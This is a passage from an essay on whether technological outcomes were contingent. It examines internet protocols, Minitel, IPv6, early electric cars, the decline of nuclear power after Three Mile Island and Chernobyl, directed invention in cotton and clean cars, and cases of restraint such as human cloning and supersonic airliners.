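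The success of TCP/IP depended more on particular decisions. If the telecommunications committee had accepted datagrams in 1975, Cerf might have stayed, and the world standard might have resembled TCP/IP but belonged to an international body. If ARPA had not paid for the Unix version of TCP/IP and forced the 1983 switch, users who couldn't wait for OSI might have bought networks from IBM or DEC instead. Pouzin wrote in 1991 that both company-owned networks and TCP/IP were quicker and easier to install than OSI.

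The two American mandates also fit Arthur's advice that governments should act early. ARPA's deadline worked in 1983, when it applied to a few hundred computers. The Commerce Department's rule failed. It applied to the whole federal government and came seven years later, when TCP/IP already had many users.

### Minitel and OGAS

France built a mass network under very different institutions. From 1982 its telephone authority gave subscribers a small terminal called Minitel, at first as a replacement for the printed directory. By the mid-1990s there were more than six million terminals, and people used them to book trains, check bank accounts and exchange messages. The network behind them used virtual circuits. The French government had stopped funding Cyclades after Pouzin publicly criticised the "national monopolies".

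Driscoll describes Minitel as a state-run platform that gave access to other suppliers' services. The telephone authority added charges for many of these services to the caller's telephone bill and gave the supplier a share. Minitel is good evidence that a centrally controlled network with built-in payment could attract millions of ordinary users, years before the World Wide Web did. It closed in 2012, but its decline is weaker evidence that such networks have to fail, because by then it was competing with an internet that companies all over the world were improving.

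In 1962, the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov began planning a computer network to help manage the whole economy. The plan, later known as OGAS, would have linked thousands of computer centres. In October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it at a meeting of the Politburo, which approved only a reduced version. Ministries then built separate, mostly incompatible systems.

Benjamin Peters's history of the project, *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), attributes the failure more to rivalry between Soviet institutions than to backward technology. Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, the two most powerful men in the government, were absent from the 1970 meeting. Their support might have changed the decision, but approval alone would probably not have produced a working national network, because the ministries would still have had reasons to withhold information about themselves.

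In 1971, Chile's socialist government started Project Cybersyn, its own network for managing industry. The American Historical Association (2019) describes it as completely independent of ARPANET. So the idea of connecting computers across a country appealed to governments with very different aims.

### The American backbone

The US government paid for the network and then handed it to private firms. *Internet Ascendant, Part 1* (2020) dates the first step to 1983, when military sites split off from ARPANET and left a research network that civilians could eventually take over. The National Science Foundation (NSF) later funded a national *backbone*, the high-capacity lines that connect regional networks, but restricted it to research and education, so companies that wanted to carry business traffic had to build their own. The NSF relaxed its rules in 1992 and retired its backbone in April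 1995, leaving commercial carriers to exchange traffic with each other.

Some private ownership was hard to avoid once companies had built their own lines, but the government had more choice over the terms. It could have kept a public backbone alongside the private ones, or regulated how carriers connected to each other, as it did with telephone companies.

The spread of fast home connections could also have gone differently. In *The Contingent Internet* (2016), David Clark, one of the internet's early designers, recalls a telephone executive who resisted the idea of home broadband in the 1990s, saying, "If we don't come to your party, you don't have a party." Telephone companies saw little reason to pay for expensive lines over which other firms would sell services. Clark gives much of the credit for home broadband to cable television companies, which began to offer it in competition.

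### What was likely and what was open

Many historians think the internet could have developed differently. Haigh, Russell and Dutton (2015), in *Histories of the Internet*, write that the global internet "was not a pre-ordained or inevitable outcome" of combining computers with telecommunications. They note that many network builders had local, educational or experimental aims, and that users, companies and officials all influenced the result.

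The builders' modest aims are weak evidence that the internet was contingent, because people can produce an inevitable result without intending it. The influence of many different choices is better evidence, but it concerns the internet's present form. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz claim only that networks were likely to be joined in some form, which is compatible with the present form being contingent.

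The Soviet Union is a harder test of the claim that networks would have joined anyway. It had capable engineers and many computers, yet its ministries failed to build a common network in the two decades after 1970. Researchers in Moscow connected to foreign networks in 1990 through a telephone link to Finland. Computers would probably have become widely connected wherever organisations were free to link them, but political institutions could delay this by many years.

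The lack of central control was a design choice, and Minitel shows that a centrally controlled network could work. Clark recalls that telephone engineers could not see how to design a network without knowing what it was for. Computer engineers were used to general-purpose machines, so they designed a network that carries packets without any information about the application. People could then introduce the Web and video streaming without modifying the network's core. The same design makes many faults hard to detect, and it divides responsibility for security among several companies.

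TCP/IP also has no built-in means of identifying a person or charging for a service, so websites have had to add passwords, card payments and advertising. If a telephone company's design had become the standard, small payments through a monthly bill might have been routine. In *Forks in the Digital Road*, Shackelford and Bradner (2024) ask what would have happened if the designers had included encryption from the start. Such questions are hard to answer because design is only one influence on how people use a network. The Internet Governance Project, reviewing a later book by Clark, argues that a design's effects on social values become clear only afterwards.

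Control over internet names was still unsettled after TCP/IP became the standard. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and it depends on a single master list. Jon Postel, a computer scientist, had long helped manage the system under US government contracts. In January 1998 he asked eight of the twelve organisations that distributed the list to copy it from his computer instead of the official one, and they did. He reversed the change after American officials objected. Later that year the US government backed a new non-profit corporation, ICANN, to manage the system, but kept ultimate oversight until 2016. A United Nations agency or a group of engineers could have taken charge without any change to the technology.

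### The slow move from IPv4 to IPv6

IPv4, the version of IP that ARPANET adopted in 1983, uses addresses of 32 bits, which allows $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, addresses. This was plenty for a research network but too few for a world of smartphones, and by the early 1990s engineers could see a shortage coming.

In 1992 the internet's leading technical board recommended replacing the Internet Protocol with one based on OSI's datagram protocol. Hundreds of engineers protested at a meeting in Massachusetts and then removed their leaders. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), an engineer who sat on another of the internet's governing committees, calls that a gross mischaracterisation in a reply titled *OSI*. Crocker thinks the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being selected, and that the engineers were angry because the board chose it before they had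 finished comparing the candidates. If Crocker is right, part of OSI might have ended up at the centre of the internet if the board had waited.

The engineers instead defined IPv6 in 1996. Its addresses have 128 binary digits, which allows about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ of them. But a computer with only an IPv4 address cannot exchange packets directly with one that has only an IPv6 address. A network that adopts IPv6 therefore still needs a way to reach IPv4 users, and gains little until many others have switched. The table gives the approximate share of Google's users who connected over IPv6 at the start of each year, according to Google.

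| Year | Share using IPv6 |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 1% |
| 2015 | 5% |
| 2017 | 16% |
| 2019 | 25% |
| 2021 | 33% |
| 2023 | 41% |
| 2025 | 46% |
| 2026 | Just under 50% |

The central stock of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, but IPv4 survived, largely because of *network address translation*. This method lets all the devices in a house share the router's one public address. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own and adds a number that identifies the connection. The reply includes that number, so the router can look it up in a table and send the page to the laptop. There are about 65,000 possible numbers, so one address can serve a whole household or, with larger equipment, many customers of an internet provider.

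Address translation is a gateway device like the rotary converter, but it let more devices join the old system instead of helping a new one spread. This removed much of the urgency from switching. Address translation also makes it hard for a device behind a router to receive a connection that someone else starts, which complicates internet calls and online games. The programmers who deal with this problem are rarely the ones who decide whether a network adopts IPv6, so it has put little pressure on network owners.

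Newcomers have often moved faster. The Indian mobile operator Jio opened in 2016 and soon had hundreds of millions of customers. It could not have given each of them an IPv4 address, so it built its network around IPv6. Most Indian users now connect to Google over IPv6, while in some countries fewer than one in ten do. Mobile networks that give phones only IPv6 addresses still run translators, because many websites can be reached only over IPv4.

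## Statistical estimates of what would have happened otherwise

The history of the internet suggests that ARPA's 1983 deadline helped TCP/IP win, but it doesn't show how much. Some economists try to measure such effects by comparing firms, places or countries that faced different conditions, then using the differences to estimate how one would have fared under another's conditions. The estimates are often precise, but they are reliable only if the comparison is sound.

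### Electric cars and the power grid

Petrol cars made up about a fifth of American production in 1900, and electric and steam cars shared the rest, according to Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. Ten years later petrol cars dominated. The usual explanation is that electric cars cost more and could not travel as far. *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) tested this explanation with a database of more than 36,000 car models that American firms produced between 1895 and 1942.

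Electric cars were more expensive on average, mainly because their makers aimed at richer buyers. Anthropocene's *Q* (2021) reports that electric and petrol cars with similar features cost about the same. The two types also had similar ranges until the mid-1910s. An electric car of the 1910s could go about 90 miles on a charge.

Taalbi and Nielsen then estimated why a firm chose one type of car over another. They knew where each model came from, so they could match it with the local roads, petrol supply and electricity supply. A choice model of this kind estimates how much each condition raises or lowers the odds that a new model is electric. In its simplest form it is

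$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bG + cR$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model is electric, $G$ is the local electricity supply and $R$ is the extent of paved roads. The data determine $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose a firm has a one in four chance of choosing electric, or odds of 1 to 3. If a better grid multiplies those odds by six, they become 2 to 1, and the chance of choosing electric rises to two in three.

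Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing quickly. Paved roads also helped, because heavy batteries made electric cars perform badly on rough country roads. In Taalbi and Nielsen's simulations, most producers would have chosen electric cars if the country had reached its 1917 or 1922 level of electrification in 1902. Electric cars might have taken 68 to 79% of the market if the grid had been 20 years ahead, according to a commentary by Bakker (2021), *Infrastructure killed the electric car*.

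This estimate depends on how well the model separates the effect of the grid from other things that made a county suitable for electric cars. Places with early electricity were often rich cities, where people made short trips and could afford a second vehicle. Taalbi and Nielsen allowed for roads and local market conditions, but the estimated effect of the grid may still include some of these differences. The simulation also combines conditions that never existed together, pairing the power stations of 1922 with the cars, batteries and oil industry of 1902.

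A better grid would have given drivers on long journeys more places to recharge, but it would not have made recharging fast. At 90 miles a charge, a 300-mile trip needed three stops of several hours each, while the driver of a petrol car could refill in minutes from a can bought at a village shop. Petrol holds hundreds of times as much energy per kilogram as the lead batteries of the time. Engines waste much of that energy, but the gap was still so large that no electric car could carry enough for a day's touring.

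Farmers were also an important part of the market. In 1920 about three American farms in ten had a car, but fewer than one in ten had electric light. Bringing the 1922 grid forward to 1902 would have done little for them, since that grid barely reached the countryside. Federal loans for rural power lines began only in the 1930s, under the New Deal. A 79% share is therefore hard to believe as a share of all cars bought, but more plausible as a share of producers' choices, which is what the model explains.

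Taalbi and Nielsen think the most likely alternative was a divided market, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. The historian David Kirsch had suggested the same. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that with a divided market, carbon dioxide emissions per mile from personal transport could have been up to 75% lower in 1940.

Electric cars did not come back as the grid kept expanding after 1910, which the two historians take as evidence of lock-in. But petrol cars were also improving quickly. Cadillac introduced an electric starter in 1912, which spared drivers the hand crank, and Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 in 1908 to less than $300 by the mid-1920s. Petrol cars may simply have become better value. This explanation overlaps with lock-in, because their makers could afford such improvements partly because they already had the customers. Mass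 production might not have cut the cost of a battery as much as that of an engine, since much of a battery's cost is its metal.

Recent evidence supports the general idea that early infrastructure matters. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision*, by van Dijk, Delacrétaz and Lanz, examines how electric car sales responded to new charging stations in 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017. The first stations had a lasting and growing effect on sales, while later ones added less, according to the MIT Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research's summary of the paper. But Norwegians were buying cars with lithium batteries and large tax advantages, so the size of the effect can't be applied to 1902.

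Building the American grid 15 or 20 years sooner would have been a large change to history, requiring far more capital and probably a government willing to pay for lines that private companies considered unprofitable. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that electric cars failed because they were bad cars, but it is weaker evidence that a small event could have made them succeed. The outcome was probably more contingent in cities than in the countryside.

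### Three Mile Island and the synthetic United States

Economists can compare the thousands of separate choices that early carmakers made, but the American nuclear industry is a single case. On March 28, 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island (TMI) in Pennsylvania partly melted after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. The accident exposed nearby residents to less radiation, on average, than they received from natural sources in two days, but American regulators issued no new construction permits for decades after it. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) uses a method called *synthetic control* to estimate what would have happened without the accident.

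The method builds an artificial comparison country out of real ones. Researchers choose a weight $w_j$ for each country $j$ that did not experience the event, so that the combination

$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}$

follows the affected country as closely as possible before the event. They then keep the weights fixed and follow the combination afterwards. Suppose one country had 10 reactors in 1970 and 20 in 1978, while another had 30 and then 40. Giving each a weight of one half produces 20 and then 30, which exactly matches a third country that had an accident in 1979. If the first two later reach 30 and 60 reactors, the synthetic country has 45. If the real one has only 33, the estimated effect of the accident is a loss of 12.

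Poberejsky and Gex built their synthetic United States from countries that kept expanding nuclear power after 1979, above all France, Japan and the Soviet Union.

| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 |
| 2010 | 105 | 295 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

The gap in 2020 is 188 reactors, which the paper rounds to 200. The counts appear to include reactors still under construction, since far fewer than 119 were operating in 1980.

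There are several reasons to doubt such a large effect. Poberejsky and Gex left out Belgium, Spain and Sweden because those countries also cut back, which would have contaminated the comparison. Leaving out a country makes sense if it was reacting to Three Mile Island. But if any of them slowed down for other reasons, such as cost, they are examples of what the United States might have done without an accident, and leaving them out makes continued growth look more normal than it was.

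The synthetic country also gains 168 reactors between 1980 and 2020, far more than any real country did. An ordinary synthetic control uses weights that add up to one, which makes it an average, and an average can't grow by more than its fastest-growing member. These weights must therefore add up to well over one. In effect, Poberejsky and Gex scaled up the growth of smaller programmes to match the size of the American one, then assumed that the scaled-up growth would have continued.

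Their own construction data suggest a lower figure. At the time of the accident, American utilities had 94 reactors under construction. They finished 52 and cancelled 42. Even if they had finished all 94, nearly 150 of the missing reactors would have had to come from new projects or from old plants that stayed open longer.

Poberejsky and Gex also estimate that the United States could have had 450 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, avoided 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and prevented 2.3 million early deaths from air pollution. These figures are extrapolated from the first estimate. About 70% of the extra capacity comes from assuming that a new reactor in 2020 would have produced about 4,000 megawatts instead of 1,250. That assumption depends on a statistical link between reactor size and patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources. Patenting in that category collapsed around 1980,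 but there was no such collapse in the separate categories for reactors and nuclear power plants. Very large reactors are also less practical because a grid needs enough spare capacity to cover the sudden loss of its biggest unit.

Without the larger reactors, the same calculation gives about 200 gigawatts, 31 billion tonnes and 1.2 million deaths. Even these lower figures assume that the 188 extra reactors would have been built and that each would have replaced the dirtiest fuel still in use.

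### Chernobyl and the fossil-fuel industry

A second study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), puts the turning point seven years later. On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The study compared the growth in operating reactors before and after that date in 34 countries that had ever built one. After Chernobyl, the average country added between 0.3 and 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on which other factors the calculation included. The drop was between 0.7 and 1.2 a year in democracies and at most 0.3 elsewhere.

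The three economists suspected that companies and unions with an interest in coal, oil and gas had used the public's fear to turn politicians against nuclear power, a competitor. For the United States, they combined records of campaign donations with votes in Congress from 1979 to 2014. Donations from fossil-fuel firms rose by about 40% relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more of this money were no less likely than others to support nuclear power, but afterwards they were less likely to, especially in close votes and on bills that directly affected investment in reactors.

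Newspapers showed a similar pattern. Those that had carried twice as much fossil-fuel advertising as others before Chernobyl increased their anti-nuclear articles by about a fifth more. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, so if they influenced the coverage, it was probably because editors wanted to keep existing advertisers.

In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, each of these members gave about one more anti-nuclear speech every eight months than other members did, a large increase given that the average member gave one only every four years. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' members did not talk more about hospitals or clean air, so a general concern for public safety probably doesn't explain the increase. But it began in 1987, as an election approached and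 two years after the miners had lost a long strike against pit closures. They therefore had reasons to attack nuclear power that year even without Chernobyl.

This is good evidence that fossil-fuel interests tried to take advantage of the accident, but it is harder to show that they succeeded in stopping reactors. An earlier version of the work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil-fuel reserves were large. That fits the political explanation, but a country with plenty of coal or gas also has less economic need for nuclear power. Local opposition may also have contributed to the slowdown in democracies. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) argues that democracy makes it easier for local opponents to organise against any power plant, with or without help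 from an industry.

### Why both accidents cannot explain the American slowdown

The two studies arrive at similar numbers of missing American reactors, but attribute them to different accidents.

| | Poberejsky and Gex | Makarin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| Reactors counted | Apparently includes those under construction | Operating only |
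| Comparison | A scaled-up mixture of countries that kept building | The same countries before and after |
| Missing US reactors | 188 | 173 |

If Three Mile Island had already ended the building of new plants, Chernobyl could not have ended it again. The similarity of the two totals doesn't confirm either one, because both amount to continuing the growth of the 1960s and 1970s, at between four and five reactors a year, for about 40 years.

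Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Makarin and colleagues point out that the number of operating American reactors rose steeply until 1986, and conclude that Three Mile Island had done little harm. But reactors took almost seven years to build on average, and often much longer in the United States, so utilities had decided in the early 1970s to build the plants that opened in the early 1980s. The number of operating reactors was bound to level off once the plants under construction were finished, with or without the Chernobyl accident.

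Permits are a better guide to when the decisions changed. American regulators issued 23 construction permits in 1974, none between 1980 and 2011, and the next in 2012. So Chernobyl came too late to be the main cause in the United States, although it may have helped prevent a recovery.

The same delay affects the worldwide figures. About 20 reactors a year started up in the 15 years before Chernobyl, but only four a year by 1991, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Most reactors due to open in 1991 would have begun construction around 1984, so much of the fall must reflect decisions that governments and utilities made before the accident. Simply comparing the years before and after 1986 also attributes to Chernobyl the effects of anything else that changed around then, including a collapse in oil prices early that year.

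Chernobyl's effect is clearest in particular European countries. A 1987 referendum led Italy to close its nuclear plants and prohibit new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The larger totals that Makarin and colleagues report are also extrapolations. They multiplied their smallest estimated drop, 0.301 reactors a year, by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing reactors worldwide. From this they calculated that people had lost 318 million years of life to air pollution. They warn against taking that figure literally, partly because their pollution data begin in 2001 and because they could not estimate the harm from meltdowns that never happened.

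### An industry in trouble before 1979

American nuclear power was in decline before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In *Three Mile Island* (2013), Hultman and Koomey report that 40% of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, based on data they had published in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011). Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

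Slower growth in electricity demand was one of the main reasons. From 1960 to the early 1970s demand rose by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973 growth fell to around 3%. A utility that planned for ten years at 7% and got 3% would need only about two thirds of the capacity it had expected. American utilities usually aimed to have 15 to 20% more capacity than their peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41% more. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 would have been enough to generate all the electricity it used that year.

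Costs were rising as well. Many builders started work with as little as 10% of the design complete, then had to make expensive changes. Delays were especially costly because of interest. A dollar borrowed for five years at 7% becomes a debt of $1.40, but over 12 years at 12% it becomes $3.90. Some American interest rates reached about 20% around 1980. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* cites Shoreham in New York, which took 12 years and $4.2 billion, and Diablo Canyon in California, which took 17 years and $5.6 billion.

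Safety regulation makes it harder to separate costs from accidents as causes. Makarin and colleagues cite research finding that slow licensing and orders to modify unfinished plants contributed significantly to rising costs. Three Mile Island made the rules stricter, so the accident caused part of the cost increase after 1979. But costs were already climbing quickly before the accident, and France, West Germany and Britain also had delays and overruns without a comparable accident of their own.

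Poberejsky and Gex reply that the accident changed the kind of project that utilities abandoned. Before 1979 utilities had cancelled only three reactors already under construction, but between 1980 and 1984 they cancelled 32. This is the best evidence for a large effect, since a company loses far more by abandoning a half-built plant than by dropping a plan. But the same five years also had the highest interest rates and some of the greatest overcapacity. Koomey and Hultman suggest comparing states to see whether construction slowed most where demand had weakened most. This comparison could separate the causes much better than national totals can.

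On present evidence, Three Mile Island probably led utilities to cancel some plants they would otherwise have completed, and made a later revival of nuclear construction harder. It is unlikely to have prevented anything close to 200 reactors in the United States. If it had, a few hours of mistakes in one control room would have shaped the country's whole electricity supply. Weak demand and rising costs make the slowdown look much less contingent than that, though its depth and length could still have been different.

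### Cotton machinery in the American Civil War

The effects of oil prices, interest rates and accidents on the nuclear slowdown are hard to separate because all three changed within a few years of each other. The American Civil War is a much cleaner natural experiment. In 1860 Britain's cotton mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. When war broke out in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. British output fell by as much as half, and the mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to prepare for spinning.

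*Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) uses patent records to track how British inventors responded. Compared with other spinning technology, patents rose sharply for three types of machine that were especially important for Indian cotton: gins, which separate the fibres from the seeds; machines that open and beat the cotton; and carding machines, which clean it. Simple improvements appeared within the first year, and more advanced machines followed. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, went through four gin designs in four years.

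The new machines seem to have worked. Hanlon calculates that the waste from processing Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30% between 1862 and 1868.

Prices provide a further test of the theory that Hanlon examines. When a material becomes more plentiful, more mills want machines that can process it, but the goods made from it become cheaper, which makes the machines less profitable. In the theory, which effect is stronger depends on how easily buyers substitute one material for the other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage change in relative quantities that follows a 1% change in relative prices. If it is above 1, inventors turn to the more plentiful material. If it is above 2, their improvements eventually raise demand so much that the material's relative price ends up higher than before the supply increased.

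Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when it was easier to get. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their relative prices stayed low. Each had supplied only about 3% of British imports, too little to attract much new machinery. Better machines, rather than some general effect of the war, therefore probably explain the recovery in Indian cotton's relative price. The theory itself is harder to confirm, because estimates of the elasticity range from just under 2 to more than 5.5, and the higher estimate is imprecise.

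British inventors had no control over the war, and the British government hardly intervened in the cotton market. The change in supply is therefore a convincing cause of the change in invention. But the change in supply was extreme. It cut off most of the industry's raw material almost overnight, and few taxes or subsidies have an effect that strong.

### Fuel prices and clean cars

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), by Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, measured how modern carmakers responded to much smaller changes, using car patents from 80 countries over several decades. It counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean, and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. Fuel taxes differ between countries, so firms that sell in different places face different fuel prices in the same year.

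In the study's main estimates, firms that faced 10% higher fuel prices produced roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. But firms that already had many dirty patents tended to produce more of them, as did firms surrounded by other companies' dirty inventions.

The same companies can be both path dependent and responsive to prices, as an invented example shows. Suppose a carmaker has 90 dirty patents and 10 clean ones, and produces ten new patents a year. If it follows its past experience, one of the ten will be clean. Now suppose a fuel tax triples the odds of a clean patent, from 1:9 to 3:9. The firm will then produce an average of 2.5 clean patents in the first year. The tax has a large effect, but three quarters of the firm's new patents are still dirty.

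Those extra clean patents then become part of the firm's experience. If the tax stays in place, the firm produces more clean patents each year, and they become the majority in the thirteenth year. If the government abolishes the tax after five years, the firm continues at about 1.7 clean patents in ten rather than returning to one, because it keeps the experience it gained. Path dependence therefore slows a policy's effect at first but preserves part of it after the policy ends.

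| | New clean patents out of ten |
|---|---|
| No tax | 1.0 |
| First year of the tax | 2.5 |
| Fifth year of the tax | 3.5 |
| Thirteenth year of the tax | 5.0 |
| After abolishing the tax at the end of year five | 1.7 |

In the example, waiting also raises the tax needed to change direction. If the carmaker had 990 dirty patents and the same 10 clean ones, the same tax would raise its output of clean patents only from 0.1 to about 0.3 a year. This resembles Arthur's result that the subsidy needed to revive a losing technology grows with the leader's advantage. Aghion and colleagues ran their own simulations to estimate how much carbon taxes would have to rise before clean technologies overtook dirty ones.

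Patents are a limited measure of success because they record what engineers worked on, not whether anyone bought the resulting cars, and many have little value. Fuel prices can also affect invention for reasons unrelated to policy, although a buyer who pays more for petrol has the same reason to want an electric car whether a tax or the oil market raised the price.

Past experience seems to have held back the cotton inventors much less, probably because machines for Indian and American cotton used similar mechanisms, so an engineer who could improve one could soon improve the other. Knowledge of pistons and fuel injection is much less useful for designing a battery. The cotton inventors' change of direction was also partly temporary. Patenting of the three types of machine stayed high for only a year or two after the war, as American cotton returned, but the mills kept the better machines.

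## Technologies that were delayed, limited or never built

Taxes and shortages can redirect inventors without forbidding anything. Restraint goes further, and if determinism were right, valuable technologies would hardly ever be restrained for long.

### Two surveys of restraint

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. In online comments, Maas describes a working list of about 160 candidate cases, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was, and says many need further analysis. The cases include decisions by a single country or company, agreements between several, and limits that outsiders imposed.

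Maas's list of 160 entries includes cases of deliberate restraint, such as the radioactive "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. It also includes delays that nobody chose, such as English inventors' neglect of mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Some of the causes Maas gives are doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars and drivers' wish to go touring, but the limited electricity grid is a better-supported explanation than image. The list is useful for finding cases, but not every entry is an example of successful restraint.

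AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower definition. An actor must have expected to gain substantially from a technology and given it up because it would harm others, so a company that drops a drug for fear of lawsuits would not count. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then studies promising ones, according to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists others that the group has not investigated, such as ozone-damaging refrigerants and the genetic engineering of humans.

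In a challenge trial of a vaccine, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. Researchers had run at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and scientists proposed them for Covid vaccines early in the pandemic. But nobody tested a Covid vaccine this way until regulators had approved several by the usual route. Korzekwa attributes this to the incentives of the ethics boards that review medical research, which take the blame if a volunteer dies but get little credit for the lives that a faster vaccine saves.

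AI Impacts values the lost time at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives. This estimate is hard to confirm because vaccines were scarce for months after approval, and earlier approval would have helped only as fast as factories could make doses. Korzekwa also doubts that the manufacturers would have earned much more, so it is unclear whether they resisted a strong temptation.

### Human reproductive cloning

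News broke in February 1997 that Scottish researchers had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. After about 250 failures, they had removed the DNA from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep and started it growing with an electric shock. Several people soon announced that they would clone a human, including a physicist, two fertility doctors and the Raëlians, a religious group that believed aliens had commanded it (Greely 2020, *Human reproductive cloning*). American regulators stopped the Raëlians' laboratory in West Virginia. The group moved to the Bahamas and claimed that 14 cloned babies had been born, but never allowed an independent test.

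Governments never agreed on a treaty against cloning babies, even though few of them defended the practice. At the United Nations, some countries wanted to ban all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for medical research, while others wanted to ban only the cloning of babies. In March 2005 the General Assembly passed a declaration against all human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration was not binding, according to Scoop's *United Nations Call For Prohibition Of Cloning*. A later United Nations University report, summarised by BioEdge, described cloned babies as inevitable and found that about 50 member states had bans and 140 did not.

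For the first 16 years, the bans had little to prevent because nobody knew how to clone a human embryo. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its early attempts and did not clone human embryos until 2013. In 2018 a Chinese team reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep, with two live births from about 80 embryos and six pregnancies. Human cloning then looked feasible, and many countries still allowed it, but in 2020 Greely knew of nobody who had tried to make a cloned baby or even announced a new plan to make one.

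Greely calls the absence of cloned babies a mystery. Weak demand probably explains much of it. Researchers had wanted cloned embryos as a source of cells that a patient's immune system would accept, but since 2007 they have been able to make similar cells from skin. That left grieving parents and eccentric billionaires as the main potential customers. At the rate seen in cloned monkeys, each birth would take about 40 embryos, and most pregnancies would fail. Fear of disgrace is unlikely to explain the absence on its own, because in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had produced gene-edited babies in defiance of similar norms. His three-year prison sentence may have discouraged others, but it can't explain why nobody had tried cloning in the several years before it.

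### Supersonic airliners

President Kennedy committed the US government to a supersonic airliner in 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. The aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force wanted it and feared losing the world market. The institute that supplied the proposal's market estimates had found "no economic justification" for the project, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent* (1974).

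An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a loud bang across a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance of these sonic booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing eight booms a day for five months. Only 73% of the residents it polled thought they could learn to live with them, and more than 15,000 people complained. Meanwhile the planned supersonic airliner grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and its expected boom became stronger than the ones in the test.

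In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran from home in his spare time. He sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes. President Nixon received two unfavourable reviews of the government's supersonic airliner project in 1969, tried to keep them confidential and continued the project. Richard Garwin, who had led one of the reviews, then told Congress that the aircraft would be as loud at take-off as 50 jumbo jets. In 1970 the House of Representatives approved further money by 176 votes to 172, but the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Congress ended the project the next year, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land.

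Accounts differ on what decided the vote. *The Great Boomdoggle*, a historical paper on the campaign, treats the sonic boom as the key to the opponents' victory, while Primack and von Hippel think the main reason was that Congress had better uses for the money. The economic explanation for the cancellation is more convincing, because by then Boeing itself no longer planned to put the aircraft into production.

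Congress probably saved money by stopping work on the American supersonic airliner. Britain and France continued with theirs, so their experience is unusually good evidence of what the Americans gave up. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Each cost about twice as much to run as a Boeing 747 and carried roughly a quarter as many passengers. The American aircraft would have been larger, but it would have burned about twice as much fuel per seat as a 747, and oil prices rose sharply from 1973.

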